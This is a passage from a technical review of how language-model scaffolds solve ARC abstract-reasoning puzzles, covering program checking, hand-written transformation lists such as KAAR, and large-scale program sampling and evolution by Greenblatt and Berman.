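Suppose that GPT-4 attends mostly to pair 1 of the toy puzzle and proposes "move red two cells right". Its program might be:

```
def transform(row):
    new = [0] * 6
    new[row.index(5)] = 5        # grey stays where it is
    new[row.index(2) + 2] = 2    # red moves two cells right
    return new
```

The program gets pair 1 right, but on pair 2 it puts red on top of grey and returns 0 0 0 0 2 0 instead of 0 0 0 2 5 0. The scaffold detects the error without access to the test answer and shows GPT-4 both rows.

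GPT-4 may then detect that red always stops next to grey and write the contact rule, or it may add an exception to the old rule.

| Rule | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Answer to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move red two cells right | right | wrong | 0 0 2 0 5 0 (wrong) |
| Move red two cells right, but stop at grey | right | right | 0 0 2 0 5 0 (wrong) |
| Move red until it touches grey | right | right | 0 0 0 2 5 0 (right) |

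The patched rule passes the check but fails the test, so the check is reliable only if the demonstration pairs distinguish the right rule from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found only one real puzzle in which a program reproduced every demonstration output but got the test wrong. Full-sized grids have many more cells than the toy puzzle, so a wrong rule seldom gets them all right by luck.

### Three possible sources of the gain

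A scaffold like this could help by giving the model more text to think in before it answers, by making it state a rule in words, and by turning that rule into a program that a computer can run and check.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of extra text, because it has no run in which GPT-4 wrote at similar length without stating a rule. In the closest run, GPT-4 wrote a rule and then the grid, which combines extra text with a stated rule. It solved only two more puzzles, a gain that could easily be chance because a score on 100 puzzles has a standard error of about four points.

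Other results on extra text are mixed. Galanti and Baron (2024), in *Intelligence Analysis of Language Models*, tested four small open models on 50 easy ARC puzzles, with and without a worked example of step-by-step reasoning. The models solved one or two puzzles each in both conditions. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could infer hidden rules added to games such as chess and blackjack. On one hidden chess rule, non-reasoning models reached 55% to 65%, while reasoning models stayed below 25%. But OpenAI's o3 made its large gain on ARC by writing long chains of thought, and a scratchpad added 5.75 points in an ablation in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026). Whether extra text helps seems to depend heavily on whether the model was trained to use it.

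Without feedback, Wang and colleagues' method scored 24% with written hypotheses and 23% with programs alone. They credit the hypotheses with a larger rise, from 23% for programs alone to 30% for the full pipeline. That comparison overstates the case for stating the rule in words, because the full pipeline had three rounds of feedback and the paper describes none for the programs-only run.

One of the paper's examples suggests why GPT-4's summaries added so little. The puzzle requires cutting out a small shape and placing two copies side by side. GPT-4's summary was to "expand or duplicate them according to the specified pattern", without describing the pattern. GPT-4 still wrote a correct program from this summary, so it must have worked out the rule from the demonstration pairs while writing the code.

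Writing hypotheses first helped more on easier puzzles. On 108 of the one-row puzzles from 1D-ARC, programs written directly solved 61% and programs written from hypotheses solved 73%. The paper describes no feedback rounds for either method. On 100 puzzles about transforming lists of numbers, the scores were 59% and 69%. GPT-4 could describe the rules of these puzzles reasonably well, but it often could not do so for two-dimensional grids. When people wrote the rules for the ARC puzzles, GPT-4's programs solved 38% without feedback, 15 points more than with no written rule. A good written rule therefore helps, but in that run people had already done the generalising.

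The prompt for hypotheses listed concepts that might be relevant, including symmetry, rotation, scaling, containment, drawing lines and copying objects, while the prompt for writing programs had no such list. Any gain from the hypotheses could therefore have come partly from the researchers' knowledge of ARC.

More recently, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, built an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that keeps notes in ordinary language alongside a Python model of the game. When they removed the notes but kept the code, the agent needed more actions and more rounds of code revision early on in the game they tested. The notes recorded rejected explanations and open questions, which are hard to store in a program that has to commit to one prediction. They made the agent faster, as much by helping it remember as by having it state a rule.

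The evidence is best for rules that a computer can execute and check. Feedback is the only component whose effect the experiment isolates cleanly. It added 6 points with GPT-4's summaries and 7 with human-written or human-selected rules, mostly in the first round. The largest contrast was between two ways of using the human-written rules. GPT-4 solved 19% of tasks when it wrote the grid itself, compared with 38% when it wrote programs from the same rules, before any feedback.

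That contrast still mixes two advantages. A computer runs a program without mistakes, and the scaffold could choose the best of eight programs, while the model had a single attempt at writing the grid directly. The programs-only run had 64 attempts, so its 6-point lead over direct answers mixes the same two advantages. Later results suggest that the extra attempts matter a lot. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) gave newer models a single attempt at writing a program for each ARC puzzle. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 20.75% and GPT-4.1 solved 8%.

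Executing and checking a rule gives GPT-4 little new information about the puzzle. It already had the demonstration pairs, and a Python interpreter contains nothing specific to ARC. The closest thing to outside help was NumPy, a code library with ready-made functions for flipping and rotating grids. In a pilot with human-written rules, steering GPT-4 towards NumPy raised its score from 32.5% to 37.5%, a gain of only two puzzles out of 40. So most of the gain from checking reflects rules that GPT-4 could produce but could not reliably select or carry out. It is harder to tell whether GPT-4 worked out those rules or remembered them, because the puzzles and the human-written descriptions were both public. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 some examples from a puzzle and asked for the others, it could not supply them. This is evidence against word-for-word recall, but GPT-4 could still have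 been familiar with the rules.

### Proposing a rule and applying it

In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) more directly studied the gap between finding a rule and applying it. In their similar scaffold, GPT-4 proposes five rules, a computer tests them on the examples, and GPT-4 revises the best one, for up to three rounds. The researchers then had GPT-4, instead of the computer, apply its final rules to new examples. The table shows the percentage of puzzles in which every new example was answered correctly.

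| Test | Computer applies the rule | GPT-4 applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| ACRE: which objects switch on a light | 59.0 | 47.0 |
| MiniSCAN: translating invented words into colour sequences | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| List Functions: transforming lists of numbers | 61.2 | 50.0 |
| Mini-ARC: 5 by 5 grids | 14.6 | 5.4 |

GPT-4 did better than the fall from 85% to 0% suggests. Each MiniSCAN puzzle has ten new examples, and GPT-4 still got 68% of the individual examples right, compared with 93% for the computer. A solver with an independent 68% chance of getting each example right would get all ten right in about 2% of puzzles. The loss is still large, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor a majority vote over several answers fixed it.

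Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that the model fails to understand its own rules is too strong for the list and grid tasks. The computer could not run a rule written in words, so GPT-4 first translated it into Python, often correctly. A model that can turn a rule into a working program understands the rule in at least one useful sense. GPT-4 lacked the ability to carry out many small steps without a mistake.

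*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) found the same weakness with a much simpler rule. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, had to decide whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told it to scan from left to right and change its answer to "false" if it found a counterexample. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Beger and colleagues' tests showed that much stronger models still have the problem to some extent.

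Qiu and colleagues' claim that models are "phenomenal" at proposing rules rests on the tests without grids. On Mini-ARC, which uses grids, the full scaffold solved 14.6% of puzzles, and GPT-4 answering directly solved 13.8%. Counted by individual grids, GPT-4 did much better answering directly, getting 33.1% right compared with 18.7% for the scaffold. Qiu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 reached some of those direct answers without using the intended rule, since a solver with the right rule should get every new grid in a puzzle right. However, a model that had the right rule but sometimes misapplied it would produce the same pattern, so these figures don't show which explanation is correct.

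GPT-4's written rules for grids often differed from people's. In one puzzle, based on the video game Tetris, people wrote that the yellow object drops and that any completed row disappears. GPT-4 wrote a list of conditions on individual cells, such as keeping a 1 if the cells to its left and right were 0. It also tended to repair a failed rule by adding an exception. In a puzzle about lists, it first proposed "remove the value 2", then changed this to removing 6 if there was a 6 and otherwise removing 2. The toy puzzle's "but stop at grey" is the same kind of repair, which fails when the original idea is wrong.

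GPT-4 did about as well when it wrote its hypotheses directly in Python as when it wrote them in English first. Python alone scored 13.8% on Mini-ARC and 65.6% on lists, compared with 14.6% and 61.2% for English first. Adding hints about common kinds of transformation made some of the rules easier to read but left the Mini-ARC score at 14.6%. Both results fit the view that checking the rules mattered more than how they were worded.

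Models can also get the answer right without finding the correct rule. *MIRAGE*, a synthetic test from 2025, scores inferring the rule and solving new examples separately. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) cites it as showing that models can often solve new examples without recovering the general rule. In an ARC example from Galanti and Baron, the open model Mixtral wrote that the coloured cells shift one place to the right, but its answer moved them one place down, which was correct. Running the hypothesis as a program prevents this mismatch, because the answer then has to come from the hypothesis.

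### Ranking rules by simplicity

A scaffold that collects many rules also needs a way to choose between them. The toy puzzle's patched rule and its contact rule fit the demonstration pairs equally well, but most people would prefer the contact rule because it is simpler. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff made this preference exact in a theory of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so adding ten bits cuts the weight to about a thousandth. Nobody can compute the full sum over these programs, because there are infinitely many of them.

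Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, tried a rough version on Mini-ARC. A parser extracted the objects from each grid, and GPT-4 proposed several rules in words. Each rule *h* received the score

$$\text{score}(h) = \left(1 - \frac{L(h) - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}\right) \times \text{accuracy}(h)$$

where L(h) is the length of the rule's text in tokens (words or parts of words), L_min and L_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest rules proposed, and accuracy is the share of cells the rule gets right on the demonstration pairs. The rules then voted on the colour of every cell in the new grid, with their scores as weights. For comparison, the researchers used Bayesian model averaging, which here weighted the same rules by fit alone.

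| Puzzle | Rules proposed | Cells right, simplicity and fit | Cells right, fit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd columns shift down, even columns up | 6 | 64% | 48% |
| Objects move to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Odd columns shift down, even columns up | 20 | 60% | 64% |

The three runs, on two puzzles, show no advantage for simplicity. The method got four more cells right than the alternative in one run and one fewer in another, on grids of 25 cells. Under ARC's all-or-nothing scoring, both methods solved the centring puzzle and failed the other twice. Barber and colleagues put more weight on confidence than on accuracy, and argue that their method was suitably less certain when the rules were poor. That is plausible, but three runs are too few to establish it.

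The scoring also departs from Solomonoff's theory. The length of an English sentence is a poor substitute for the length of a program, because a short sentence can describe a complicated operation. In the centring puzzle, a short but wrong rule about rotating a shape received 18% of the weight, compared with 3% when only fit counted. In the puzzle about columns, none of the rules GPT-4 proposed distinguished odd columns from even ones, so no weighting could have recovered the right rule.

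Simplicity would make more sense as a tie-breaker among rules that reproduce every demonstration pair, but the results from *Hypothesis Search* suggest that a tie-breaker would seldom have been needed. Programs that reproduced every pair nearly always solved the test too, but for 51 of the 100 puzzles, none of GPT-4's 64 attempts at a rule was correct. Later solvers tackled this shortage of correct rules by evolving written rules over many rounds.

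## Giving the model a hand-written list of transformations

Testing rules against the demonstration pairs helps only if the model proposes the right one. One remedy is for the scaffold's designer to put a *transformation taxonomy* in the prompt. This is a hand-written list of the kinds of rule to look for, such as mirroring, recolouring or moving an object until it touches something. The list can supply an idea the model would have missed, but the idea then comes from the designer. It can also draw the model away from rules the designer did not think of.

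### What a list gains and what it costs

Suppose a prompt for the toy puzzle lists "an object moves until it touches another". The model will probably try that rule early, and it is right. Now suppose the prompt lists only mirroring, rotation and recolouring. The model may then propose "mirror the cells to the left of grey". This turns 2 0 0 5 0 0 into 0 0 2 5 0 0, so it fits pair 1, but on pair 2 it gives 0 2 0 0 5 0 instead of 0 0 0 2 5 0. The list has cost the model a guess. (The mirror rule happens to give the right answer on the test, so a solver that skipped the check would have scored with it.)

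Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. The probabilities of all the rules a model might propose add up to one, so a list that makes some rules more likely must make others less likely. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Chance that one guess is right | Chance that at least one of two is right |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 5% | 9.8% |
| List that covers the rule | 20% | 36% |
| List that misses the rule | 1% | 2.0% |

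The last column is 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the chance for a single guess and the two guesses are independent. If the list covers a share c of the puzzles, the expected score is

$$0.36\,c + 0.02\,(1 - c)$$

which beats 9.8% only if c is more than about 23%. With 90% coverage the score is 32.6%, over three times the score without a list. With 10% coverage it is 5.4%, little more than half.

If an author lists the kinds of rule in the public puzzles and then tests the prompt on the same puzzles, the list will cover close to 90% of them because it was drawn from them. The public score therefore doesn't show how many other puzzles the list would cover. If the hidden puzzles mostly used other kinds of rule, the same prompt could do worse on them than a prompt with no list.

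The more guesses the solver gets, the more puzzles the list must cover to be worth having. With 12 independent guesses and a reliable way to recognise the right one, the model in this example would solve 46% of puzzles without a list, and the list would have to cover 42% of all puzzles to improve on that. A cautious author can make some guesses with the list and some without. At 10% coverage, one guess of each kind would solve 7.8% of puzzles, compared with 5.4% for two guesses with the list. At 90% coverage, it would solve only 22.2%, compared with 32.6%.

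Real guesses from one model are not independent, and a list can partly cover a rule. Still, the calculation shows that judging a real list requires knowing how many unseen puzzles it covers, how much it helps on those, and how much it hurts on the rest.

### A toolbox for GPT-4

Tan and Motani (2023), in *Large Language Model (LLM) as a System of Multiple Expert Agents*, first described the useful notions and actions to GPT-4 in words, but report that this did not work very well. They then wrote the list as Python functions. The prompt named and described 18 functions, with a worked example for most of them. Some find objects or list the positions of each colour. Others crop, rotate, flip, recolour, or fill a row, column or rectangle. Two others check conditions, such as whether two cells lie on the same line. GPT-4 had to combine these functions into a program, though the prompt allowed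 it to invent others.

A toolbox like this restricts the model less than a list of rules does. It contains no function for moving until contact, but GPT-4 could solve the toy puzzle by finding where grey is, starting from an empty grid, and filling in grey at that position and then red in the cell before it.

The scaffold also presented each puzzle in several ways. The grid view wrote out the whole grid, with letters in place of digits so that GPT-4 would not do arithmetic on colours. The object view listed connected shapes, with ten settings for what counts as an object, and the pixel view listed the coordinates of every colour. Tan and Motani combined these into 20 "agents", all the same GPT-4 but given different views of the puzzle. They ran each agent three times, with up to three rounds of feedback. They then picked up to three programs at random from those that reproduced the demonstration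 pairs, and counted the puzzle as solved if any of these got the test right.

GPT-4 solved 50 (45%) of 111 public training puzzles small enough to fit in the prompt. Tan and Motani had written and tuned the functions while working on the first 50 training puzzles, and they don't report results for those puzzles separately. Some of the solved puzzles may therefore be ones whose solutions had shaped the functions. They also argue that replacing digits with letters rules out GPT-4 having seen the puzzles before, but a model that had learned a puzzle's pattern could recognise it in other symbols.

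It is also unclear how much the functions helped. Tan and Motani write that GPT-4 solved more puzzles with the functions, but they give no figures for a run without them. GPT-4's scores in other papers are a poor baseline for the 45%, because they come from different puzzles and a very different number of attempts.

GPT-4 did badly on puzzles about scaling objects, symmetry, continuing lines and overlaying grids. Tan and Motani attribute this to the lack of suitable functions, which fits the idea that a list helps mainly with the operations it covers. However, they also list cropping as a weakness, even though the toolbox had a cropping function. In one failed puzzle, GPT-4 correctly chose to crop a 3 by 3 square but took it from the wrong part of the object. It described the rule correctly in only 8 of the 61 unsolved puzzles, so even with the toolbox it usually failed because it had not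 found the rule.

Tan and Motani also noticed that GPT-4 chose functions by their names. If they gave a useful function an irrelevant name, GPT-4 might stop using it, even though the code was the same. This is direct but informal evidence that the wording of a list affects what the model tries.

### Adding the knowledge in stages

Lei, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) ran a much better test of supplied knowledge in *From Reasoning to Generalization*. They tested four reasoning models on all 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, with and without a scaffold called KAAR (Knowledge Augmentation for Abstract Reasoning).

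In the baseline, the model writes a plan in words and then a Python program. If the program fails on any demonstration pair, the model starts over without feedback, for up to 12 tries. KAAR uses the same procedure but adds knowledge to the conversation in three stages, with up to four tries after each.

1. An ordinary image-processing program divides the grids into objects and lists them with their coordinates.
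2. The program adds the objects' properties (such as size, colour, shape, symmetry and number of holes), their relations (such as touching or containing), and counts (such as which colour is commonest or which object is largest).
3. The model chooses one or more of ten actions: colour change, movement, extension, completing, resizing, selecting, copying, flipping, rotation and cropping. Further prompts then ask for the details of each action. For movement, these include which objects move, in what direction, and where they start and end.

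In the toy puzzle, the model could already report in the second stage that red and grey touch in the outputs but not in the inputs, which is most of the rule. In the third stage, it would choose "movement" and then say where red stops. The prompt for choosing an action has no "none of these" option, so the model has to choose a listed kind of rule even when the actual rule is of another kind.

KAAR repeats the stages for different ways of dividing the grid, from simple to complicated. The paper lists 18, including the whole grid as one object, the two halves of the grid, and patches of connected cells. KAAR skips divisions that add nothing new for a particular puzzle. The first option is no division, which gives the model none of the extra knowledge.

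Lei and colleagues also tested a version that supplied all the knowledge at once and then allowed 12 tries. They left o3-mini out of that test because of its cost. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | No added knowledge | All at once | In stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 30.75 | – | 35.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 16.75 | 19.00 | 21.75 |
| QwQ-32B | 14.25 | 17.75 | 21.00 |
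| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 7.75 | 9.00 | 12.75 |

All four models gained between 4 and 7 points when the knowledge was supplied in stages. For the three models with complete results, supplying it all at once gave only a quarter to a half of that gain. Lei and colleagues' explanation is that most of the knowledge is irrelevant to any one puzzle, and the irrelevant part can hide a workable solution and make the model reason less accurately. With staging, the model never receives the rest of the knowledge if a puzzle needs only the part about objects.

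The order mattered too. When the model had to choose its actions straight after seeing the objects, before the properties and counts, scores fell by 1.5 to 3 points compared with the normal order. Swapping the properties and relations with the counts made almost no difference. A model that has to name the kind of rule before examining the objects closely may well commit to the wrong kind, although the experiment cannot show that this caused the drop.

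### How well matched the baseline is

Lei and colleagues describe the comparison as 12 tries against 12, but KAAR gets up to 12 tries for each way of dividing the grid. On a hard puzzle, it can therefore make many times more tries than the baseline. Giving the baseline more tries would probably not have closed the gap, because its score levelled off after about eight. But each division gives the model a different description of the puzzle, and some of KAAR's gain could come from the variety of descriptions rather than from the knowledge they contain.

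o3-mini also did better than the baseline when it wrote programs without a plan, solving 32.5% of the puzzles, again with up to 12 tries. KAAR's advantage over that score is 2.5 points, or 10 puzzles, compared with 4.25 points over the baseline. Lei and colleagues chose the version with plans as the baseline because it did best for most of the models.

The comparison between staged and all-at-once knowledge is better controlled, because both versions had 12 tries per division and the same information. Lei and colleagues also ran a similarly well-controlled test, in which they removed everything they had added to an earlier system's list, including symmetry, holes, touching and some ways of dividing the grid. Without these additions, the three models scored 1.75 to 3.75 points lower. A longer list thus gave a higher score, provided the model received it a little at a time.

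### A list outside its own domain

KAAR's results on two tests that don't use grids come closest to showing what happens when a list leaves out the rules a test needs. In List Functions, a model infers a hidden program that changes lists of numbers, and in Simple Turing Concept, the program changes strings of zeros and ones. Lei and colleagues ran KAAR first with its knowledge of ARC and then with knowledge they had written for each test. The scores are percentages.

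| Test and model | No added knowledge | Knowledge for ARC | Knowledge for this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| List Functions, o3-mini | 76.0 | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| List Functions, QwQ-32B | 69.2 | 68.8 | 72.8 |
| Simple Turing Concept, o3-mini | 55.0 | 55.5 | 60.5 |
| Simple Turing Concept, QwQ-32B | 48.5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

The knowledge written for ARC gave no benefit on the new tests. Scores rose by about 4 to 5 points only after people had studied those tests and written down what mattered in them. Lei and colleagues present this as evidence that their staged method transfers. It does, but a person has to write the relevant knowledge each time.

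The wrong list also lowered scores by at most one point, far less than the fall from 5% to 1% in the illustrative calculation. KAAR first tries each puzzle with no added knowledge, which probably protects it, much as mixing guesses with and without the list does in the calculation. But these tests are an extreme case. An ARC puzzle of an unlisted kind still looks like the listed ones, so the list could mislead a model more easily there than on a string of zeros and ones.

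### Three examples in a prompt

A list can also be very short. *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) describes a scaffold in which four agents with different prompts work on a puzzle and a final call to the model chooses or corrects their answers. One of them, the Direct Chain Agent, is prompted to work out which cells changed and which stayed the same, and then to propose three possible rules. The prompt gives mirroring, periodicity based on a count, and colour mapping as examples. The agent must write a program for each rule, run it on the demonstration inputs and discard any rule that does not match perfectly.

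The model doesn't have to choose from these examples, so they should restrict it less than KAAR's ten actions. None of the three fits the toy puzzle, so the model would have to think of contact on its own. Asking for three rules at once may also stop it from settling on its first idea.

On the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, this agent alone solved 89 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same model solved 71 with a baseline prompt that asked it to find a rule, check it and write out the grid. We can't attribute the difference to the three examples, or even to the request for three rules, because the agent also wrote and tested code, worked in two turns and sampled its answers at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more varied. Kankariya and Arık compare whole agents, which does not isolate the effect of the list.

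Their other results give little reason to think the hints helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 96 puzzles when they ran the baseline prompt 16 times and took the most common answer, while the full four-agent scaffold solved 94. The agents whose prompts contained more specific advice did worse than the Direct Chain Agent. One, told to search the corners of the grid for a small cluster of cells that might be a key to the colours, solved 38. Another, given gravity, attraction and alignment as possible reasons for an object to move, solved 50. These agents also differ in many other ways, so the figures are only suggestive, but Land found that such hints lowered his own solver's scores.

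### How the puzzles are spread over kinds of rule

How much a list can cover depends partly on how the puzzles are sorted. Lei and colleagues sorted the 400 public evaluation puzzles by their main transformation and counted 55 about movement, 129 about extension, 115 about recolouring and 101 others. A list of just those three transformations would therefore cover about three quarters of the set. But a model told that a puzzle is about movement still has to work out what moves, which way, and what stops it. An entry such as "move until contact" is much more specific but covers far fewer puzzles. The list's author has to trade coverage against specificity, which the illustrative calculation leaves out by keeping the 20% fixed while the coverage changes.

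KAAR's list of ten actions includes both movement and extension, but the gains differed. KAAR helped most with movement, where QwQ-32B solved 8 more of the 55 puzzles, and only a little with extension. Lei and colleagues point out that many extension puzzles work cell by cell, so dividing the grid into objects helps little, and that others require the model to track several objects at once.

Another way of counting gives a lower figure. According to *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), only about 40% of ARC puzzles involve objects, so a scaffold built around objects cannot help with the rest. In the illustrative calculation, a model given a list that covered exactly that 40% would score 15.6%, still well above the 9.8% without a list.

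A finer classification comes from Ingram and Merritt (2025), in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, who sorted the 400 public training puzzles into nine categories. They worked from re-arc, a collection of programs that generate new examples for each of these puzzles, and grouped the puzzles by the operations in the code. The commonest category is about topology, meaning how regions connect and enclose one another. Other categories include repeated processes and the packing of shapes into a space. Ingram and Merritt estimate that 35.3% of the puzzles fall into categories that suit transformers badly. (A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models.)

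A simple set of rules applied to the code put 97.5% of the puzzles in the right category. The categories are therefore well defined, but a solver may not be able to recognise them, because it sees grids and not code. When Ingram and Merritt trained an image classifier on the grids alone, it was right 36% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. It recognised 95% of the topology puzzles, as one would expect if it leaned towards the most common answer. If the categories are this hard to recognise from the grids, a model given all nine could easily pick the wrong one. Lei and colleagues found that models also chose poorly when asked for the best way to divide a grid, so KAAR tries the divisions one after another.

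Ingram and Merritt also checked their categories against an earlier experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained a separate image-based transformer for each of the 400 puzzles, on up to a million examples. The average success rate was 77.7% in the category best suited to transformers and 51.9% in the two least suited. On one packing puzzle it was zero. Each network had seen examples of only one rule, so knowing what kind of rule to expect is evidently not always enough. This finding applies only partly to a language model that writes programs, because the computer does the packing when it runs the program.

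Lists of single transformations should be less useful on ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* notes that most puzzles in the original set take only one or two steps and that their types of transformation follow regular patterns, which solvers could exploit. The newer puzzles often chain several steps, each depending on the one before. Ten actions give ten possible one-step rules but a thousand three-step sequences, even before the details of each action are filled in. KAAR nevertheless raised o3-mini's score from 3 to 10 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The two weaker models tested solved none without KAAR, and 3 and 4 with it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the knowledge was useful beyond the set for which Lei and colleagues first assembled it.

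### Whether the author's knowledge counts against the score

Hand-written lists can be defended in the same way as object parsers, because ARC assumes that every solver has core knowledge. Lei and colleagues make this argument and contrast their approach with training a model on thousands of artificial ARC puzzles, which they think goes against the purpose of the test.

The defence is strong for KAAR's first two stages. Objects, contact, counting and symmetry are all on Chollet's list, and the program computes them the same way for every puzzle. The defence is weaker for the ten actions, which Lei and colleagues partly took from an earlier solver and extended by looking at the training puzzles. It is weakest for Tan and Motani's functions, which they may have tested on some of the same puzzles they used for tuning.

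Each entry on these lists may be harmless by itself, but the list as a whole gives the model information about which transformations ARC puzzles tend to use. Any large language model already has the concepts of mirroring and cropping, along with thousands of others that the puzzles rarely use. A child attempting a first ARC puzzle has the core knowledge but lacks this information about which concepts to try. If the list raises the chance of the right rule from 5% to 20%, for example, that fourfold increase is worth two bits, equivalent to shortening the description of the rule by two binary digits.

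People can pick up the same information by practising on the training puzzles, which exist for that purpose. A person who has done fifty of them will also start to look for mirrors. But if the model had read the training puzzles and written the list itself, the list would be evidence that it can generalise. Lei and colleagues wrote the list instead, so the model has to select transformations from it and apply them. That is still an achievement, since the list contains no finished solutions, but it is a smaller one than the score suggests.

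Lei and colleagues did at least extend their list using the training puzzles and test it on the evaluation puzzles, so the gain holds on puzzles the list was not written for. It is still unclear whether it holds for kinds of rule they did not foresee, because neither they nor Tan and Motani report the gain separately for puzzles the list covers and puzzles it misses. KAAR's category of "other" puzzles can't be treated as the ones the list misses, because the ten actions include flipping, copying and cropping, which could cover many of them. A direct test would be to delete one entry, such as movement, and measure how much of the gain remained on the 55 movement puzzles.

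Leaving the list out of the prompt does not always remove its author's knowledge. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, gave two small Qwen models written guidance on grid transformations, collected their successful attempts at ARC puzzles, and trained the models on these attempts with the guidance deleted. The larger model had mentioned the guidance in three quarters of its successful attempts. After the training, it still referred to the deleted guidance in 37% of its attempts at the 400 evaluation puzzles. We can't tell from the success rates how much the guidance contributed, because practice on thousands of puzzles would also help. But a model trained this way can retain a hand-written list in its weights, and anyone testing it with a bare prompt would then mistake the list's contribution for the model's own ability.

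## Searching over many written rules: from sampled Python to evolved English

Some designers use a hand-written list to improve each of the model's guesses. Others expect most guesses to be wrong, so they have the model write many rules and use the demonstration pairs to pick out the good ones. In 2023, *Hypothesis Search* collected 64 written rules per puzzle. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle.

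### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

Greenblatt's prompt in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* was about 30,000 tokens, including images. It showed every grid as a picture and as text. When a puzzle's input and output grids were the same size, the text labelled each cell in spreadsheet style, listed the cells of every connected shape, and often listed the cells that changed. For pair 1 of the toy puzzle, the changes would be roughly "red to black at A1, black to red at C1". The prompt also contained several hand-written examples of careful reasoning from a puzzle to a program.

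The rest of the scaffold worked as follows.

1. GPT-4o writes about 5,000 programs, and a computer runs each one on the demonstration inputs.
2. If fewer than 32 programs reproduce every output, the scaffold picks the 12 most promising of the failures. GPT-4o sees what each of these produced, with the wrong cells listed, and writes about 3,000 revised versions in total.
3. The programs that reproduce every demonstration output vote on the test answer, and the scaffold submits the three most popular grids.

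The vote matters when programs agree on the demonstration pairs but not on the test, as the toy puzzle's patched rule and contact rule do. It favours the answer that GPT-4o's programs produce most often.

Greenblatt tuned the prompts on training puzzles and on 100 of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, then measured the score on a different 100.

| Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved (%) |
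|---|---|
| 1,024 from the first prompt | 25 |
| 1,024 from the final prompt | 30 |
| 2,048 from the final prompt | 34 |
| 5,120 from four versions of the prompt | 37 |
| The same 5,120, plus about 3,000 revisions | 50 |

With the final prompt and no revisions, each doubling of the number of programs added about three points. In that range the score for *n* programs is roughly

$$34 + 3\log_2\!\left(\frac{n}{2048}\right)$$

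so every further point costs more than the last. Greenblatt estimates that reaching 50% by sampling alone would have taken 100,000 programs with the final prompt and 1.5 million with the first one. The 3,000 revisions did the same work far more cheaply, by fixing about a fifth of the puzzles that sampling had left unsolved. GPT-4o made off-by-one errors very often, so many of its failed programs may have contained the right idea with a small mistake.

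The 50% caused some confusion at first because Greenblatt compared it with a record of 34% on the private puzzles, when other solvers had already done as well or better on the public ones. ARC Prize then ran his solver on the semi-private set, and it took first place on the public leaderboard. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it scored 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle, while GPT-4o by itself scored 5%. Using 2,048 programs instead of about 8,000 should lower the score by around six points, which would account for nearly all of the drop from 50%. The gain therefore seems to hold on puzzles that neither Greenblatt nor, presumably, GPT-4o had seen.

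### Evolving the programs

Jeremy Berman (2024), in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, extended the single round of revision into several generations. He used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took much of the prompt from Greenblatt. The model first writes up to 250 Python functions. The scaffold ranks them by how many demonstration outputs they get completely right, and then by how many individual cells. It asks for ten revisions of each of the ten best functions, then five revisions of each of the five best of those, and repeats that last step once. It stops early if a function reproduces every demonstration output. Chollet and colleagues call this kind of cycle a *refinement loop*: try a candidate, return its errors, revise it and try again.

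Selecting only the best functions can discard a useful one. If 30 functions solve the first two demonstration pairs and a single function solves the third, the 30 will crowd out the one, although it may contain the missing idea. Berman therefore ran a parallel track that put several functions into one prompt, chosen so that at least one did well on each pair. He calls this pooling. In the toy puzzle, "move red two cells right" solves only pair 1 and "move red one cell right" solves only pair 2. Given both, a model can infer that red ends up beside grey each time.

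This solver wrote up to 500 functions per puzzle and scored 53.6% on the semi-private set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored 14%, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

It is less clear that evolution was the reason. Berman tested it on 60 training puzzles, with 200 functions for each. Writing all 200 at once solved 42 puzzles, and writing them in four generations of 50 solved 45, a difference that could easily be chance. Nineteen of the 45 solutions came from the later generations, but the single large batch evidently found most of the same answers without feedback. Greenblatt's results suggest that the test may have been too easy to show the benefit, since his revisions added 13 points on the evaluation puzzles but only 6 on the training puzzles.

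### Instructions in English

In 2025 Berman kept the evolutionary scheme but replaced the Python functions with plain English instructions, as he explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. This time he used Grok-4, a reasoning model from xAI.

1. Grok-4 writes 30 instructions for turning the input grid into the output grid.
2. Further calls to Grok-4 apply each instruction to every demonstration input, as if it were the test. The scaffold compares the results with the correct outputs and gives partial credit for correct cells.
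3. If no instruction gets every pair right, Grok-4 revises each of the five best separately. It sees the instruction, the grids it led to, the correct grids and a marked-up list of the differences.
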